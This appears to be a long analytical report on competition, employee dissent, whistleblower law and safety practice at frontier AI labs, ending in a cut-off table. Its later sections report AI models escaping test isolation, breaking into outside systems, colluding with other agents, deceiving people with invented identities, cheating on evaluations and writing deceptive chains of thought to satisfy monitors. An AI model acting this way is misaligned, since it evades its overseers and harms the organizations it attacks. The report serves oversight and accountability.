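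The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers broke no rules in launching Challenger and did not believe they were taking an unacceptable risk, according to Psych Safety's summary of her account. They had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Each flight that returned safely with some damage made the same damage less alarming the next time. Vaughan had begun her research expecting to find that managers under pressure had gambled with other people's lives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

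Much of the commission's evidence fits this explanation. NASA classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and after one eroded in 1985 it placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy then waived that constraint for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly, the strongest objector, had accepted some damage within the range of past experience, since his main chart that night gave reasons why flights had continued despite the erosion. There was also schedule pressure. The commission's staff asked Mason about Mulloy's complaint that Thiokol's advice would prevent NASA from launching until April. Mason said such remarks made little difference to him, but Boisjoly felt that management was under a lot of pressure. NASA may have tolerated the damage out of habit, and its managers may have demanded proof that evening because of the schedule.

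The remedy depends on whether the main problem is that managers knowingly trade safety against profit or that they sincerely believe the danger is ordinary. In the first case, heavier penalties should change their choice, much as a larger loss from disaster did in the two-lab game. In the second, a penalty for causing a disaster will seem irrelevant to them. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which involved a careful weighing of costs and benefits. Vaughan also acknowledges cases where people did make this calculation, such as Ford executives' written comparison of the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with the cost of the deaths a redesign would prevent.

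AI labs have taken some warning signs seriously. The Hugging Face attack led to pauses, and a source told Axios that it changed how the labs thought about scaling up safely. But Astra was released even though testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. That more closely resembles the Challenger decision, in which missing evidence also did not prevent the launch.

Alarm has also reached more senior people in the AI labs than it did at NASA. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Wiblin. So at Anthropic, at least, ignorance of the general danger can't explain a decision to go ahead. But a chief executive who fears AI in general may still not hear about a fault in a particular model, which is the kind of information NASA's senior officials lacked.

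### Authority to stop the work

Unlike Boisjoly, anyone on an offshore oil rig in the United States may stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage, and the employer may not punish them for it. The government adopted these rules after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Work resumes when a designated person decides that the danger has passed. This reverses the burden that Lund described, because a worker's doubt is enough to stop the job and someone else has to justify restarting it.

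Because Hardy would not launch against the contractor's advice, Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch by repeating its initial advice against it. That decision belonged to Thiokol's managers, whom its engineers could only try to influence. Boisjoly accepted this in principle, telling the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's views and then decide.

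An AI lab could not easily copy the oil rig's rule. When a worker smells gas and reports it, somebody can usually check within hours. AI researchers often disagree about whether a danger exists at all, and a risk that might appear two models later is hard to call "imminent". If each of several thousand employees could halt a release, the most anxious one would in effect set the schedule. A lab could instead give the power to a few named safety researchers and let the board overrule them only in writing. The board would then have to hear the warning before deciding, though it might still decide badly.

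### Objecting from inside

Staff have no veto, so they have to rely on persuasion. Wiblin thinks objections from staff and outsiders have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put into them. He gives two reasons: many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff who come to see them as the villains will be harder to keep and replace.

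His own example of Anthropic's draft federal bill only partly supports this view. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrode state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. But Anthropic had been circulating the draft privately, which made it hard for staff to object until it leaked. Outsiders were criticizing it loudly by then, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to employees. Wiblin thought the promised changes fell short because they wouldn't let states halt dangerous training.

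At OpenAI, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, tried to preserve written chains of thought. They feared a race towards designs that would be more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni posted an outside proposal against such designs in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August 2026 he and others had written their own version, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times. Korbak had argued that METR needed more access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him METR's main technical contact.

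OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the beginning of October. All three say they had raised safety concerns and worked with outsiders as their jobs required. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak says he was given this reason only verbally and without details. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs, and it objected to the use of disappearing chats on Signal, a messaging app. All three deny leaking anything.

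OpenAI's research leaders said the three safety researchers the company fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They also referred to a further breach of trust, which they did not describe, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

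Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and it may have legal reasons for keeping the evidence private. But even if the dismissals were justified, vague reasons can discourage other staff, because they don't know which conversations would get them fired. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it can't share, and argues that it would have to win back trust by sending signals that require some sacrifice. A modest step would be to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as the researchers requested in a letter to the board.

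OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including a commitment to keep advanced models monitorable. The three researchers may therefore have influenced its stated policy but lost any way to check whether the company follows it.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a safety team. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that it was unclear what the researchers had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he was really fired for raising a security concern with the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Each dismissal has a possible innocent explanation, but the number of dismissals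 may matter more to a researcher deciding whether to speak up.

### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns no longer has to persuade a manager. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after what he called a long disagreement with its leaders over priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. When OpenAI closed his Superalignment team, it said it would integrate the work across its research. OpenAI had credited ten researchers and other non-administrative staff on a safety grants programme in December 2023, and only three of them were still at the company.

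Leike joined Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed later that year, which strengthened a rival lab. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started a competing company.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported parts of them. Within a week, Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had agreed with him.

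Much of this was already under way when Coxon posted. Pachocki had just published his own support for slowing down. Members of Congress had introduced two bills on advanced AI in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the lab leaders' appeal, and the House had one working week left before the midterm elections. Coxon drew far more attention to the issue and probably made it easier for others to speak, but there is no sign that his leaving by itself changed a decision at Anthropic.

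Timing seems to matter a great deal. When researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026, one of them citing ethical concerns, Axios noted that the subject got little attention in the White House or Congress. Coxon resigned after agents had broken into real companies and METR had published its account of one attack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Korbak had helped METR with that investigation from inside OpenAI, so some of the evidence that made Coxon's resignation persuasive came from staff who had stayed.

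### Threats and petitions

OpenAI's employees showed their collective power in November 2023. After the board removed Altman, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that it reinstate him and resign. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, so the board risked losing almost all of the company's staff, and Altman was back within five days.

The board could meet the demand at once, nearly everyone supported it, and the signatories could work elsewhere. Many also held equity that was likely to lose value if the company collapsed. A demand to delay a profitable model would be harder to organize, because equity would discourage employees from signing. The episode also restored an executive whom the board had removed, so it shows that staff can overrule a board, but not that they would do so for safety. Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, three of the employees best known for worrying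 about safety, appear not to have signed, according to Transformer.

The public letters that followed contained no such threat. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They wanted companies to let staff criticize them and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. The letter helped make whistleblower protection a political issue, but OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 suggest that it did not settle how far employees may go in raising concerns.

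"Pacing the Frontier", a much bigger effort, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,100 people signed it at its launch in July 2026, and senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among the signatories. By the autumn Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they were 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which would put the labs' total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

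The letter was easier to sign because it appealed mainly to governments. An employee could support a slowdown for everyone without asking their own company to fall behind, which is how a worried person should behave in a coordination game. But executives could also agree with the letter and change nothing until a government acted.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern. The attacks by the companies' own agents would have been reason enough to pause, so it is uncertain how much the letter contributed. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. If the signatories influenced OpenAI that summer, they seem to have affected when it trained its models more than whether it did.

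### What the law protects

If a manager ignores a warning, an employee could turn to whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but the Right to Warn signatories pointed out that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report activities at their company that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If employees show that a protected report contributed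 to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in pretraining who discovers a danger may fall outside it. Protected reports can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The act doesn't list journalists or evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who took a warning to one of them instead of a senior manager might not be protected.

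Two other routes depend on someone having broken a rule. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, US securities law protects employees who report that it has misled its shareholders. An employee who knew the company had understated a danger in its prospectus might have a stronger legal position than one who knew only that the danger existed.

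A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would treat a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety as a reportable violation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect the person who gives a warning, but it would not require anyone to delay a model.

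### Talking to reporters without a name

By November 2026 staff had seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outsiders, and some chose to speak anonymously. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

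According to the sources, a model can learn to cheat during reinforcement learning if cheating earns a higher score, and more capable models are better at it. The sources also said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote deceptive chains of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, employees' first step, noticing a problem, is becoming less reliable as the models grow more dangerous.

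Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's claim that senior people worry most. Both could be true if executives worry greatly about AI in the long run but have not taken in their own researchers' latest findings.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that it had already delayed pretraining. In their quoted replies, neither company disputed that employees had these doubts.

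Mills's report is good evidence that a serious dispute existed in both companies, because two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one person with a grudge. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models were too dangerous to release, because the sources published no test results that others could check. Some sources were outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many had tested the models themselves and how many had heard about them from the same few colleagues. Nor can readers rule out other motives, such as influencing an internal argument or making an unreleased model sound impressive. The number of sources is also little evidence of how common their view is, since Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees and worried people are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter.

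### How much power scarcity gives them

Wiblin's argument assumes that labs badly need to keep their staff. This is plainly true of a few people. In January 2026 three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI, and OpenAI's head of applications announced the news herself (Fortune, 2026). Companies that compete this hard for individual researchers have reason to listen to them. In this respect competition helps concerned staff, because being able to join a rival strengthens a researcher's position.

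Some employees have more of this power than others, however. Losing a pretraining expert may set a company back by weeks, while losing a safety researcher can even speed up the next release, because that researcher might have asked for a delay. In August 2026, the departures of OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics became public in the same week as those of two senior business executives. The company was then rebuilding its leadership to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The article does not suggest that losing the head of safety held the plan back.

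Even employees who are hard to replace have little influence when they act alone. Suppose that losing one key researcher sets a lab back by a week, and that a researcher threatens to leave unless the lab delays a release by four weeks. The executives would lose less by letting the researcher go. They would give way only if at least five people made the same threat and the executives believed them. If new recruits could make up half of each loss, it would take nine. A few dozen capabilities researchers acting together could therefore have more influence over a release than a thousand people who sign a letter without making any threat.

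No group of that kind has publicly tried it over a safety decision, and it may be becoming less likely to work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if models take over more of the research too, a lab will lose less progress each time a researcher leaves.

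## What outside checks find about lab safety practices

Employees seldom see inside rival labs. Outsiders know less about each lab than its employees do, but they can judge several labs by the same standard. By late 2026, outsiders had graded the labs' policies, checked some of their promises and investigated their accidents.

A bad result doesn't prove that competition caused it. A lab might skip a test because a rival is about to release a model, but also because the test is too expensive, somebody was careless, or nobody yet knows how to run it well. The pattern of failures helps somewhat in telling these causes apart. Competition should mainly reduce work that delays a release or gives away a secret. If a task is just new and difficult, organizations without commercial rivals should fail at it too. And if companies under similar pressure get very different results, their own priorities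 must matter.

### Safety scores

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and governance. They used evidence on 37 indicators from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence ran up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers, averaged them within each area and then averaged the six areas.

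The table compares the overall scores, out of 4.3, with those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
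| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |

The three leaders' scores barely changed. OpenAI lost a grade because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3. The gap between Anthropic and xAI changed more, growing from 1.5 points to 2. These companies compete for many of the same customers and researchers, so competition alone can't determine how careful a lab is. Being behind can't fully explain it either, since Meta and xAI were both trying to catch up, and Meta's score rose while xAI's fell. The earlier summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already described this widening gap and attributed it to the lack of a common regulatory minimum, which let a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglected basic ones.

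The scores have several weaknesses. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it lacks some important information, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft. Companies also lose points for not responding. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in 2026, which may account for part of its fall, although reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, one reviewer was new, and the institute had added two indicators, so a change of a few hundredths isn't meaningful. A company can also raise its score slightly by agreeing with its graders, because two of the other indicators give credit for completing the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

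Mistral, which finished last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, so the complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why the company had published no safety framework.

The averages can also hide reviewers' main concerns. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition where one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements make sense if the new framework is more detailed but less binding. Someone who read only the grade could think that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

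The lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above D+, and reviewers called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". The grades are low largely because no one knows how to control such a system, but that doesn't explain why companies keep building towards one without a plan. Competition is a plausible reason, though some executives may not believe in the danger. Reviewers found that Mistral's leaders often played it down.

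According to its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to create reputational pressure to counterbalance competitive pressure that may reward profits over safety. The institute thus starts from the view that competition is a problem.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, technology companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, including testing their models and protecting them from theft. Academic researchers scored 16 of these companies on how well their public conduct matched their promises, and published the results in August 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent.

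For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Those six were therefore possible to keep, so immature science doesn't easily explain a low score on them.

Competition at the frontier doesn't explain the pattern well either. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They include the companies racing hardest to build the most capable models, so if the race were the main reason for broken promises, they should have scored lower than companies such as Adobe and IBM. But they also have more money, more safety staff and more journalists watching them, which could outweigh any harm from the race. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps because they had promised things they were already doing.

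Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. But the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and a careful company may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 also had few frontier models worth stealing.

At the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the companies that promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had one in the summer of 2026. Writing a framework takes some thought, but it doesn't require delaying any model, and several direct competitors published theirs. Indifference, or reluctance to make promises that others could enforce, seems a better explanation than lack of time.

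### Less time to test

Competition should do the most damage by reducing the time labs spend on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut testing periods from months to days. Outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released in 2025. The newspaper's sources thought the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its lead.

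OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten known tests without weakening them, because a program can repeat them much faster than a person can. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People have to explore a model to find abilities that nobody thought to test for, and a week gives them little time to do that.

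The comparison with GPT-4 fits the argument about competition, because OpenAI had fewer close rivals when it tested that model than it did two years later. It doesn't prove the argument, since OpenAI was also releasing models more often by 2025, and a modest update to a familiar model needs less testing than a large advance. This is still better evidence than the scores, because people involved in the tests gave the hurry to release as the reason.

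By 2026 the labs were testing for a wider range of dangers, but often too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Tests that finish this late can't prevent harm from that use. No other company in the institute's index disclosed how its outside tests related to internal deployment, so OpenAI's disclosure exposed it to criticism that the others may equally deserve. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

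Competition gives labs a clear motive to use models internally before completing tests, because internal use speeds up their research and neither customers nor rivals can see whether the tests are complete. But habit would produce the same result, because the labs designed most of their testing around public releases, at a time when a model in internal use could do little harm.

Time and money probably matter more for another gap, which is that none of the companies ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. In these trials, one group of people attempts a task related to a dangerous activity with the model's help and another group attempts it without, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps. Researchers have to recruit participants, supervise them and wait for results. A rich lab could pay for this, so time is probably the greater obstacle, and a delay hurts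 a lab more when rivals are close.

Outside testing also depends on the labs' cooperation. Reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their testers. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment doesn't make a test worthless. The testers' freedom to publish a bad result without the lab's permission matters more, and the companies disclosed little about that.

### Late and missing system cards

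Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published no comparable document until late August. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless.

A lab that has finished its tests can write up the results in days, so a gap of several weeks suggests that the tests weren't finished or that nobody treated the document as urgent. The delay alone doesn't show whether the lab was hurried or careless. Google's and OpenAI's explanations raise a different problem, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a lab that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can also decide which ones need a card.

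A model card may contain little detail even when it is published on time. In the card for Llama 4, Meta stated that it had assessed whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks with certain weapons. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta did not disclose the method or scope of those tests, or how the model ranked under Meta's own safety framework.

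*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their chemical and biological tests of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. These reports were among the most detailed available. All three had gaps, but each contained useful details that the other two lacked, so the labs could improve their reports by copying one another. The gaps seem to reflect a young field more than a race between labs, since a lab can hardly claim that competition forces it to hide a detail that a rival has published without apparent harm.

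A system card also describes a model at its release, but labs often keep older models on sale for customers who have built products on them. According to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 available after it produced banned content in ten out of ten attempts, even though the newest version had a fix. Withdrawing the old model would have inconvenienced customers who had built on it, which Anthropic would have had a reason to avoid even without a rival.

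### Rules that depend on rivals

The clearest sign of competition is in the safety frameworks themselves, where labs have written their rivals' behaviour into the rules.

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or below. If the risk was still "critical", it could not develop the model further. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the danger had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

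There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would normally prevent 20 serious attacks a year. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of the attackers can switch to it, and OpenAI's safeguards may then prevent only two attacks while still annoying as many legitimate customers as before. But every lab can reason this way, so the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but a company can keep that promise by being only slightly stricter than a very careless rival.

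Anthropic's change went further. Its original framework of September 2023 committed it to pause training or delay deployment if it couldn't apply the safeguards its models' capabilities required, with exceptions for an extreme emergency. By the spring of 2025, a footnote also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, published safety goals and some outside review.

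One of Anthropic's reasons was its usual argument that if a lab pauses alone, less careful labs set the pace. It also said the thresholds had been harder to measure than it expected. The second reason has nothing to do with rivals, and the dispute over the 1.97 figure suggests the difficulty was real. But uncertain measurements could equally have been a reason to pause earlier.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, and that all the developers now held that strict rules needn't apply when competitors don't follow similar ones. The institute believes this encourages a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had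 a lasting replacement.

A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one if it works like the copying strategy in the simplified race game, where a lab starts out careful and stays careful as long as its rivals do. Anthropic's condition instead depends on how far ahead the company is. Its lead has been short at best, so the condition may seldom be met, and it is least likely to be met in a close race, when competition creates the most danger.

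The labs' public support for a slowdown in mid-2026 had a similar weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause. Some labs paused training on their own that summer, but only after their models had caused real incidents.

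These changes meet one of the tests for the claim that competition raises risk, since the labs lowered a standard and gave rivals' conduct as a reason. However, a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise anyway could use its rivals as an excuse. Nobody can point to a model that the old rules would have stopped and the new ones let through, so the changes have reduced what the public can count on but may not yet have affected any decision.

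Stricter wording would not be enough unless someone had the power to enforce it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment over executives' objections. Unlike most developers, xAI relied heavily on numerical benchmarks in its framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Reviewers want numbers from the other labs too, but xAI had no procedure linking a bad score to a release decision, so they judged its limits "effectively non-binding".

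*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn partly from other high-risk industries. It points out that legislation now uses developers' safety frameworks as a reference. If lawmakers take common industry practice as their standard, a clause that one lab wrote to keep up with its rivals could shape the law.

### When models under test reached real systems

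In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

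The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

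At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests going back to April. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that a misconfigured evaluation run by an outside company had given the models access to the open internet. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* also blames a vendor for the unintended access. Inc. Russia reports that Meta's systems also gained unintended internet access during safety tests and broke into outside systems.

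*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes two more cases. During an evaluation by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, agents escaped their test environment and deceived people with invented human identities. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures other issues, such as what the developers did and when they disclosed it.

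In each case, isolation failed because an environment that people believed was closed had a way out. Testers have a good reason to reduce a model's safeguards to measure the worst it can do. But the environment is then everyone else's main protection, so it needs to be much stronger than for an ordinary test. In Anthropic's case, that protection depended on another company's settings.

The labs' monitoring also failed. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, several days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one. If the labs had watched their tests closely enough to stop an escape, they would not have had to learn about one from the victim or a later review.

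These failures can be explained without competition. The British institute sells no models and has no market share to lose, yet its environment also failed, which suggests that nobody had yet learned to contain agents this capable. The misconfigured evaluation looks like an ordinary mistake. Competition could still have made such mistakes more likely by pushing labs to build and test stronger models before improving their test environments, but the investigations have not established that it did. The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* suggests another way competition could weaken safety. Labs reward models for completing tasks and compete on benchmark scores, so a model that puts safety ahead of its reward may lose ground to rivals. That is plausible, but the editorial gives no example of a safer model losing ground for this reason.

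Secrecy may have done more harm. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months before it became public. If so, other labs missed a warning that agents supposed to be working alone could find ways to communicate, as agents also did in July. A company has a commercial reason to keep such a failure quiet, but embarrassment and fear of lawsuits would also lead it to do so.

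OpenAI's outside investigators struggled to get the full data and could not question the model involved, according to the Hindustan Times editorial. A company has good reasons to control access to its systems just after a breach, but the public then has to rely on the evidence the company chooses to share.

### Plans for a model that resists control

The incidents made it urgent to know what a lab would do if it lost control of a model. Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in frontier AI, looked for published plans for this at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its chief scientist is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight wanted a procedure written in advance that a lab would start as soon as it detected a model trying to get around human control. The procedure should set out which permissions the lab would remove, who could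 keep working with the model and under what conditions, and when the lab would shut it down completely. Guidelight also examined how the labs log and monitor their systems, whether they stop a system after repeated violations, and whether they use independent auditors.

Most of the five had published no such plan. OpenAI did best, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had suspended work and described the steps it took, according to ZURB. OpenAI also had the most notorious escape, which partly explains its score because it gave the company a chance to use its procedure. Anthropic and Meta did worst, although Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's index. The two results are compatible, since a lab can publish a great deal about its tests and very little about emergencies, but they show how much a ranking depends on what the graders choose to measure. Adler's past at OpenAI might raise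 doubts about the result, although he has often criticized the company in public.

Guidelight could assess only public material. A Google spokesperson said the report did not reflect all the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an internal plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting access, suspending work and shutting a model down, and had already used it.

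Competition is a weak explanation for the missing plans. A few pages on who may switch off a model would not delay any release and would tell a rival little about how to build a better one. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, cites legal risk as well as competition. If a company publishes a very specific promise and then breaks it, customers could sue it for false advertising. That would explain why a careful lab might keep its plan private, but outsiders then can't tell that lab from one with no plan.

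## When labs delayed or withheld models, and what it cost them

Most labs have published no plan for stopping a model that resists control, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training or withheld models during 2026. If they did so out of caution and gave something up, these decisions are the strongest evidence against the view that no lab can act cautiously while competing with others.

| What the lab held back | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
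|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June | Anthropic has since released updated versions |
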